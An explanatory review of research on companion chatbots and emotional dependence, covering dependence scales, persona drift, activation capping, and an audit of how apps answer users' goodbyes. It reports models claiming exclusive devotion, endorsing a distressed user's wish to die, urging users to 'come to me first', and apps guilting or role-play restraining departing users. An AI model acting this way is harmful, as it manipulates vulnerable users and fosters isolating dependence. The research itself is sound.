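# Companion and role-play chatbots and emotional dependence: what chat logs and experiments show

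## What are companion chatbots, and what counts as emotional dependence on one?

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies sell some chatbots for this purpose, and people use others the same way. Nearly all current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. Many people enjoy the company without becoming dependent on it. Others come to rely on the chatbot for comfort, and some find that they cannot stop using it, or that it has taken the place of other people or their own judgement. Estimates of the size of this last group depend a good deal on how researchers define and measure dependence.

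### From ELIZA to Character.AI

People responded emotionally to chatbots long before chatbots were fluent. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by finding patterns in what the user typed and rephrasing it. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) recount in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people who tried ELIZA felt that it truly understood them, and some asked for time alone with it.

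Replika, which came out in 2017, is the best-known dedicated companion app. The user creates a character and talks to it over weeks or years. In one survey that Smith and colleagues cite, 88% of 145 Replika users called the chatbot their partner. Character.AI is instead a platform with a vast stock of characters. Users either pick one that somebody else has made, such as a romantic partner, a fictional hero, a mentor or a therapist, or write their own by giving it a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Rise of AI Companions*). But most British adults who want companionship or emotional support from AI use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, according to a survey by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

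Therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured mental-health programme, are a separate product. The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), by Li, Geng and colleagues, found that evidence of short-term symptom relief was clearest for these chatbots, and warned against applying it to open-ended companions.

Classifying companion chatbots by product has limited use because people use the same product in several ways. Zhang and colleagues found that 41% of the Character.AI users they studied described their main chatbot relationship in ways that fitted more than one type of use. It helps to classify conversations instead. In companion dialogue, the chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant, and the user is there mainly for the relationship. In role-play, the chatbot, and often the user too, speaks as a fictional character. In task dialogue, the user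 wants to get something done, such as writing an essay or code. In support dialogue, the chatbot helps the user through a difficulty, and it succeeds if the user's life outside the chat improves. A user can move between all four types in one evening with the same character.

### How a language model keeps a character

By default, a trained language model usually writes like a polite assistant. A companion product gives it a different manner mostly through text. Each time the user sends a message, the software assembles a document that begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that the user normally does not see. Next come the character description ("Mira, a sarcastic ship's engineer who has known you since school"), any stored notes about the user, the conversation so far, and the new message. The model then continues the document in Mira's voice. The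 software rebuilds the document for each new message, adding the latest exchange.

In the usual set-up, the conversation does not change the model. Mira exists in the document, so she can stay consistent for an hour but lose track of something from last month once the old exchange no longer fits. To fix this, the software saves facts such as the user's name or a parent's illness and adds them to later documents. This stored memory has often worked badly. Smith and colleagues describe a sample of 120 Replika forum posts, with about 3,000 comments, in which users complained of having to remind their companions of their own names and interests, though they expected such limits to disappear soon.

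Whether users feel remembered also depends on more than the chatbot's memory. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week experiment in which only some participants talked to a model with access to their earlier chats. Among the rest, those with a warm, sociable version rated it 13 points more personalised, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those with a cool one.

Companies can change any of these layers or the underlying model, so an agent's personality and boundaries may shift over time, as Li and colleagues note. These shifts are inconvenient for researchers who want to repeat a study and can be much worse for users who were fond of the old version.

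### Use, attachment, reliance, dependence and harm

Hours and messages measure how much someone uses a chatbot, not whether they depend on it emotionally. A hypothetical translator might open an assistant sixty times a day to check idioms but readily switch to a cheaper rival. Her screen-time log would look much like that of someone in love with a chatbot.

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another and feels distress at separation, though whether the psychological term fits a chatbot is disputed. For example, a retired bus driver chats with his Replika for twenty minutes after supper, and he was low for a week when an update changed its tone. He uses it far less than the translator uses hers, and he also plays cards on Thursdays and sleeps well.

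A nurse comes home from a bad shift, tells a chatbot what happened, calms down and goes to bed. This is emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage one's feelings. She has no bond with the chatbot. Any other would do, and on other nights she rings her sister.

Reliance becomes emotional dependence when it turns compulsive, exclusive or hard to stop, or when it weakens the person's own judgement. A student, for example, has twice deleted his companion app and reinstalled it the same night, and he no longer trusts that he is right to be angry until the character agrees. He is dependent by this definition, even though his marks and friendships have not suffered so far.

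Harm means that someone's life gets worse, and it can happen without attachment or dependence. For example, a woman in her first week on a character platform might tell a bot about her divorce, and the bot, playing a cruel character written by a stranger, might mock her and leave her shaken for days. Harm can also occur with attachment alone. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down.

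Nguyen and colleagues give the most careful account of where reliance becomes dependence, which they call "emotional overreliance". In research on AI-assisted decisions, the line is fairly easy to draw because a person relies too much when they accept a wrong answer from the system. Comfort isn't right or wrong in that way. A line based on intensity would force researchers to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask whether the reliance is compulsive, exclusive or corrosive of autonomy, and they record harm separately. This seems right, and it lets researchers study how often dependence goes with harm, which a looser definition would settle in advance.

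### Asking people

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, many of which draw on addiction research. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, developed a 20-item questionnaire for Chinese students that measures loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, object that most such scales combine everything into one score. Someone who uses a chatbot intensively to work faster can get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

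The LLM-D12 (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by scoring two kinds of dependency separately. Six items measure instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model for decisions and mental work ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). Six measure relationship dependency ("It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others"). People answer on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral midpoint.

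The team started with 26 items and gave them to 526 people in Britain. They used half the sample to look for groups of answers that rise and fall together, then confirmed the grouping on the other half. A two-trait model fitted the answers much better than a single-trait model, although the two traits are strongly correlated, at about 0.7. Later work found the same two traits in Spanish. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), by Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, also found them but had to drop one item. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* found them too.

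Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency in their sense need not mean dysfunction, so a high relationship score is easy to misread. Two of the six relationship items concern sharing details of one's private life and treating the model "as if it were a genuine companion". The bus driver would agree with both, but his score would reflect attachment and openness and would do little to indicate whether he could stop using the chatbot.

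The scale also barely covers loss of control. The team dropped several items about time and self-control because they gave erratic results, and took this as a sign that reliance on language models differs from internet addiction. The wording of the items could also explain the results. All seven items that failed the first quality check were reverse-worded, so that agreement meant less dependency, and respondents often have trouble with such items. The item that the Turkish team dropped was also reverse-worded.

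How often people used a model, together with where they used it, on what device, and by voice or text, accounted for only 16% of the variation in instrumental scores and 19% in relationship scores. Heavy use therefore seems to be a poor guide to either score. But nearly everyone in the sample was a heavy user (the average was 8.5 on a frequency scale from 0 to 10), which makes a link hard to detect.

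Plainer questions may work better for measuring emotional dependence in the stricter sense. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* used four statements, including "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", and measured frequency of use separately. Those four statements had not been validated before. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* adapted questions about human relationships and robots, replacing the original partner with a language model. Even when answers to such questions are consistent with each other, it may still be unclear whether a teenager means the same thing by needing a chatbot as by needing a boyfriend.

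None of these scales can diagnose dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, so a score only shows whether a person is higher or lower than others. Self-reports also depend on what people notice, what they will admit, and how the question is asked. When Zhang and colleagues had Character.AI users choose one primary purpose, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% of the same people used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that counted as companionship, which is a low threshold. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a later study of the same platform, began with the single-choice question but switched in the second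 round to a separate rating for each purpose.

### Reading transcripts and watching behaviour

Chat logs record what people actually wrote, so they avoid the problems of faulty memory and embarrassment. Researchers collect chat histories that users donate and mark each message for particular behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues defined 14 behaviours, including treating the AI as a genuine companion ("You're not just an app to me. You're my friend."), claiming that nobody else understands, being distressed at losing the chatbot, and trying but failing to stop using it. Three to five people coded each transcript independently, and a label was kept if a majority chose it. Their agreement before discussion was decent, with a median of 0.73 for these behaviours on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

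Sharing one's private life is on the list of behaviours, but Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence. Role-play can also make the labels misleading, since a user who writes "I can't live without you" may be speaking as a fictional character. The team removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play.

Most of what transcripts miss happens when nobody is typing. The student's two attempts to delete his app would not appear in the log unless he mentioned them. Coders found compulsive return only once in 12,726 user messages, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, partly because it was the behaviour they agreed on least. Many logs are also short. Among participants with usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day.

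Behavioural data, which companies already collect, can fill some of the gap. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft has judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. But long sessions and daily use could equally reflect pleasure, habit, compulsion or homework.

At the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. These people also reported far more separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, averaging 65.6 out of 100 against 35.9 among those who left. Some of the goodbyes were surely just politeness, since people also say please and thank you to machines. But the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, which suggests that something besides politeness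 had grown. Goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version of the model, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards. A goodbye shows that the ending meant something to the person, but not that they would struggle without the chatbot.

### What kind of study can show what

Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial, assigning 2,028 British adults by chance to talk to either a warmer or a cooler version of the same model. Groups formed this way start out alike on average in loneliness, age and even unmeasured traits, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the version. The researchers did not randomise people between a month of conversations and a single one, so differences between those two groups could have other causes. The trial tested weekday conversations of five to ten minutes among ordinary adults, most of whom had not sought companionship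 from AI in the past year.

A correlational study measures which things tend to occur together, without intervening to change them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found lower well-being among those who came mainly for companionship. The chatbot may have displaced better company, or unhappy people may be more likely to look for companions, as the researchers also acknowledge. Adjusting for age, gender and relationship status removes only the differences that those questions capture. Following the same people over time helps establish which change came first, but a third factor, such as a divorce, may still have caused both.

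Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to join a study or a group within it. Only 237 of the 1,131 Character.AI users in that survey donated chats, and they may differ from those who didn't. Surveys of current users also miss people who left because they got bored or because it went badly, so estimates can be too high or too low. The Spanish test of the LLM-D12 admitted only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. That sample is reasonable for checking a questionnaire, but it can't be used to estimate how many Spaniards are dependent.

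Since every study uses its own scales, researchers often convert results into standardised effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average person in one group scores higher than about 58% of the other group. Surveys often report a standardised coefficient instead, which is the number of standard deviations the outcome shifts when, say, chatbot use is one standard deviation higher. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters with the AI for a month ended it 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who discussed politics. The average person in the first group therefore scored higher than roughly 48% of the second. A trial with two thousand participants can detect a difference this small, though hardly any of them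 could have noticed it in themselves.

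## How do emotional and role-play conversations change what a model says?

Some replies directly encourage dependence. The chatbot claims to love or need the user, invites the user to rely on it alone, or discourages them from leaving or turning to other people. It may do this because the company gave it a persona that talks this way, because the user asked it to play a lover or best friend, or because it drifted into doing so in a conversation where nobody had asked for it. The cause matters because a company can quickly rewrite a persona but can't fix drift by deleting an instruction.

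### Personas and requested roles

When the system prompt is hidden, users can't tell how much of a companion's behaviour comes from the company. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and gave it a goal for each conversation. Twenty-two adults chatted with Day for a month, about 75 hours in all, before the researchers revealed these goals. Sometimes Day kept asking about one subject ("I want to know more about how that made you feel"), and some participants felt pushed. At other times it said it was bored and changed the subject, which they took as the AI seizing control. Learning about the goals empowered some participants and disenchanted others, who now saw Day as being controlled by someone else. Day's goals were fairly harmless, but a company that wanted longer sessions could put its own goals in the system prompt.

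Researchers have run larger tests of role-play that the user asks for. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a character card with a name, a relationship to the user and a temperament, and had another model play the user. The study used 1,300 such pairings to test for 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation, control and encouragement of self-harm, so only some of the failures concern dependence. On average, the companion behaved harmfully in 9.8% of one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of seven-turn ones.

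Longer dialogues give a model more chances to fail, which could account for this whole rise even if the character's influence on the model doesn't grow. A model with a one-in-ten chance of failing at every turn would fail at least once in about half of its seven-turn dialogues. The simulated users were also instructed to press for the harmful behaviour. Failure rates differed far more between models than between dialogue lengths. Averaged over the four lengths tested, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.8% of dialogues and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%, so playing a companion evidently doesn't force a model to behave badly.

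A model can also gradually lose the character it was assigned. In an experiment with Llama 2 70B, an older open model, the model strayed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected reason, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt carries less weight relative to the text after it as the conversation grows. A companion can therefore revert to a polite assistant. Persona drift, as the term is used here, is the opposite change, away from the assistant character that the model learned in training.

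### Finding the assistant inside the model

To study drift, researchers need to measure how far a model has moved from its assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this measure inside the model rather than in its replies. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier work had shown that some character traits correspond to directions in this space, so Lu and colleagues looked for one that corresponds to being the assistant.

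The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models, which anyone can download. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five instructions for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations across those that were to get one vector for each role.

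They then put the same questions to the model without a role, or with an instruction to respond as itself, and averaged again. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average for the default assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

The model's position during any later reply is the projection of its activations onto v, or how far they extend in that direction. The lower this value, the further the model is internally from its usual assistant self and the closer it is to playing somebody else.

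The existence of this axis proves little, since one can always subtract one average from another. Stronger evidence is that a separate analysis found a similar direction. When Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, they found evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. In the middle layer of each model, the similarity between this direction and the axis was above 0.71, where 1 means identical.

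Pushing activations along the axis also changed the model's behaviour. When asked its name while acting as a software debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Pushing harder tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the question.

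### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues next had other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) pose as users and talk to each of the three models for up to 15 turns. The study included 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. The models under test had no system prompt or assigned role.

The three models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Llama moved further in philosophical conversations about AI than in therapy-like ones. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

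Lu and colleagues then tested how well a numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message could predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how much the position had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and less on its previous position.

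These models seem to match the user's tone at each turn, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because it suggests uncontrolled movement away from where they started. In one example, a user had Qwen play a broker of insider information and then asked ordinary practical questions about investing. Qwen moved back into the assistant range by itself. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

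The prediction result is less decisive than it looks. The messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, and just distinguishing a question about code from a confession about trembling hands would predict position fairly well. Users also respond to what the chatbot has said. A warm reply draws out a more intimate message, which draws out a warmer reply, so a conversation can drift far even if the model has no tendency to keep drifting on its own. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature were particularly associated with low positions, and someone who is falling for a chatbot is likely to send many of both.

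Lu and colleagues had Qwen take on a role, measured how far it had moved from its usual assistant character, and then asked a harmful question. Qwen complied more often the further it had moved, but the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). Harmful answers were very rare when it stayed close to the assistant. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more. Leaving the assistant character seems to make bad behaviour possible, and whether it happens seems to depend on the new character. A companion that is warm, funny and sensible about the user's other friendships could presumably be just as far from the assistant as a possessive one.

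### The conversation with Llama

The clearest example of an assistant turning into a companion is a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress who expresses a growing attachment to it. Llama is stiff at first and says that its primary goal is to provide assistance and answer questions. Later it tells the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", which is untrue in the sense a lonely person would care about. Anthropic, the AI company that several of the researchers worked with, writes that Llama gradually positioned itself as the user's romantic companion. Llama's position on the Assistant Axis falls slowly throughout the conversation.

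The user then says that they no longer want to talk to anyone else, and Llama continues as their companion. When the user finally says that they want to leave the world behind, Llama endorses the wish and does not respond to it as an emergency.

Qwen made the exclusive promise more explicitly in a similar conversation. Its user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen offered to be someone who would always listen. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and added that it would never ask them to change that. Nobody had told either model to be a lover or a sole confidant, though the users pushed for these roles. The transcripts show that this can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for conversations that might go wrong.

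The transcripts also come from fairly old models. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most would still help with a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

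Some newer models still act as devoted companions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight consumer models from four companies with simulated users who began with ordinary topics, such as homework or small talk, and grew steadily more attached and dependent over up to 12 turns. In a control condition, the same users stayed businesslike. Judge models scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). Under full pressure from the attached users, six of the eight models encouraged the bond more than in the control condition. Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who was handing over decisions, "Yes, come to me first", and added that it was available around the clock and saved time compared with chasing opinions.

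The two exceptions were Claude models, whose scores stayed flat or fell slightly as the pressure increased. GPT-5 scored higher than in the control condition, but its scores did not rise from turn to turn. Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it had human qualities rose by about a third of a point per turn. Emotional pressure doesn't make every language model take on a companion's role, at least within 12 turns.

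The measured size of these effects depends on which model does the scoring. The main judge, a Claude model, and a second judge, a GPT model, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favoritism by the Claude judge probably doesn't explain Claude's good marks. But the worst model scored 7.1 times as high as the best with the Claude judge and 2.4 times as high with the GPT judge, and the two judges' scores led to different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them.

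### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant end of the axis allows harmful replies, holding the model there should prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which changes the activations while the model is writing:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays the same. If the projection is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. Capping changes the activation only when the projection is below τ, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed vector at every token.

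The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-played and default answers, roughly where the typical assistant answer lies. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama.

They measured the effect on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request, such as a trafficker or a hacker. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% (Anthropic reports roughly 50%). Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. The emotional intelligence result is the most relevant here, because a model held to a consultant's manner might well have become worse at handling feelings. But that test has only 171 questions, and it doesn't measure whether a model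 is good company over months.

The evidence on companionship comes from a few replayed conversations. With capping, Llama still engaged with its emotionally attached user but gently suggested connecting with other people, and it identified the later messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen also stopped presenting itself as its user's only confidant. However, the replays reused messages that the user had written in response to the uncapped model, and a real person would have replied differently to the capped model's answers.

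None of the four areas that Lu and colleagues measured was companion role-play. Their therapy-like users wanted help with a difficulty, like the graduate student who wanted to understand why minor feedback felt paralysing. A user who picks a pirate or a boyfriend from a menu wants the model to move away from its assistant persona, and a strict cap on that movement could spoil a healthy game. All the users in the study were simulated, though people read the transcripts of the measured conversations to check that they sounded natural. The three models were not frontier models even when the study came out, and none reasoned step by step before answering.

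The right setting for the cap also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure with Qwen in 31 languages. The similarity of each language's axis to the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In every language except English, the model's normal assistant state already lay below the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set for English. A company that applied the English cap everywhere would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, especially those with little training text. The basic method carries over better than the English setting does. Across nine languages, a strong push towards the assistant end reduced harmful help from 51% to 23% of requests.

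### Drift without emotion

Emotional conversation may be less special than these results suggest, because *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found a change in manner after long coding sessions. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from people who used AI coding agents, some of which ran to thousands of steps. At various points they copied the session and asked the model an unrelated personal question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler text.

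A typical model said it had no preferences after the filler, but after the coding session it might say it preferred Python and praise its instant feedback. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the assistant's manner. After one representative session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. An extension in September 2026 found the largest shift yet, 1.20 points, in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

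Ding and colleagues found the shift in Qwen3-32B after all 57 sessions, while Lu and colleagues found that their models, including Qwen3-32B, stayed assistant-like while coding. These results appear to conflict, but the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered questions about code, and Ding and colleagues recorded what it wrote when someone interrupted the work with a personal question. A model could easily stay assistant-like while it debugs and still talk more freely about itself afterwards. The shift usually came early and then stayed about level or shrank a little, so it doesn't seem to build up slowly.

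The size of the loss is uncertain. The main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, but when Ding and colleagues pooled five judges, the loss was about 1% of the scale, and the judges disagreed on whether scores fell or rose. Ding and colleagues put more trust in the relative differences between models and in features that can be measured without a judge, such as how often answers contain hedging.

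Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens before the question brought nearly all the models back to the top of the scale. In it, the model is told that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about its relationship with the user, and is then shown a plain answer to a coding request. The result is encouraging for such a short addition, but the reminder more or less contains the answers that score well on the scale. Ding and colleagues also found that restating the original instructions worked as well, and that on a separate test of output formats, so did an exchange that didn't mention identity. They therefore describe their reminder as a general reset.

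A companion app could insert something similar every few turns. The coding sessions didn't test whether it would still work when a user pleads with the chatbot to say that it loves them. Nor does a model make anyone dependent by saying that it likes Python. But the sessions do cast doubt on the idea that only emotional or philosophical talk leads the assistant to depart from its usual manner.

### Settling into a pattern

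Long conversations sometimes end in the same way however they start, which researchers call an attractor state. In the best-known case, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. In more than 90% of these conversations, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a sparse exchange of symbols, a pattern Anthropic named "spiritual bliss".

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models. Each model, when paired with itself, settled into its own recognisable style, whatever the topic. When different models were paired, their styles became more alike, though some changed more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily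 adopted its partners' styles.

One proposed explanation for the bliss state is that each copy of the model returns the other's warmth slightly more strongly, and the increases compound. The same could plausibly happen between a person and a chatbot over many evenings, but the evidence comes entirely from models talking to models. People get tired, go to work and have friends who interrupt, and any of these might break the loop. Isolated users have fewer such interruptions, so if the loop does occur with people, it should be strongest for the users it could harm most.

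### What training rewards

Companies turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by training it on preferences. In the usual method, raters compare two replies to the same conversation, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices. The predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Suppose a user writes late at night that nobody else understands him. Reply A says that the chatbot does understand and will always be there. Reply B is also kind, but asks whether he has told his sister. If only 60% of raters prefer A, it still scores about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards A in similar conversations. Each rater sees one conversation, usually someone else's, and chooses a reply before anyone knows what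 happened next, so the score doesn't reflect whether the man called his sister that week.

Training on human ratings also rewards agreement, which is why researchers generally blame it for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users and flatter them. But Ko and Geiping note that sycophancy also appears in models whose training relied on feedback from an AI applying written principles, so human raters' taste for flattery can't be the whole explanation.

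Sycophancy and encouraging dependence are different behaviours. Singh and colleagues note that a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without forming any bond, or try to form a bond that the user never asked for. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companionship behaviour, counts sycophantic agreement separately from replies that present the chatbot as better than human company. The two tend to go together. When Singh and colleagues analysed their seven measures of how far a model encourages attachment, they found mainly that all seven rose and fell together, but a second pattern separated encouraging dependence from accepting human qualities. Training a model to stop flattering people might therefore not stop it from encouraging them to turn to it first.

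Singh and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training explain the differences between companies' models. Size evidently doesn't explain them, since GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano had nearly identical overall scores, 0.40 and 0.39, while models from different companies were often far apart. But a company's models may also have learned from much of the same text in earlier training, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two explanations. Kirk and colleagues' finding that relationship-seeking has risen across 100 models is equally consistent with training rewarding warmth and with companies deciding to make warmer products.

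A model may also express devotion without having been rewarded for warmth. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma before and after its assistant training and found that the vectors for individual roles were almost identical. The model had already learned these roles from books, scripts and forums, and the later training mainly made one of them the default. In much of that writing, someone who confesses that they are alone and in love gets an intimate reply, so a model may produce devotion because it is a plausible way to continue the scene.

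If so, the assistant might still act as a user's lover even after companies removed every bias from their ratings, unless they also trained it to keep its own character in such scenes. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by training two copies of the same model, one on ratings of single conversations and the other on how users were doing some weeks later, and comparing what each says to a lonely user.

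## What do companion apps say to keep users talking?

A goodbye is a good place to look for replies that try to keep users talking, because the user has just said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (latest version October 2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recorded how companion apps reply to goodbyes and then tested those replies on people.

To see how often users say goodbye to chatbots, the researchers searched old conversations for 60 common farewells, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, more than half contained one. This may be partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include a matching word, but the most involved users do seem to be the most likely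 to say they are leaving.

### The farewell audit

De Freitas and colleagues audited six of the most-downloaded companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, chatting with a companion for four exchanges and then sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two researchers classified each reply by hand, with almost perfect agreement.

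Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, never tried to keep the user talking. The other five apps did in 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%). PolyBuzz had the highest rate (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that nobody on the team had expected so many of these replies. The 37.4% average gives each app equal weight, however many users it has, so it doesn't estimate how often a typical user gets such a reply.

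The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% the companion implied that being left would hurt it, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16% it hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. In 13% it refused to let the user go, sometimes by describing itself physically holding them, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

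It is debatable whether all of these replies are manipulative. "You're leaving already?" is something an affectionate relative might say. "I exist solely for you" is more clearly manipulative, as is a role-played hand on the user's arm. At most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or about 13%, claimed hurt or restrained the user, which is still a lot after only four messages.

### What these replies do to people

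In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The participants then sent a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

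| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100, separate experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

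All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. The best-known figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after a reply that hinted at one more thing. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer.

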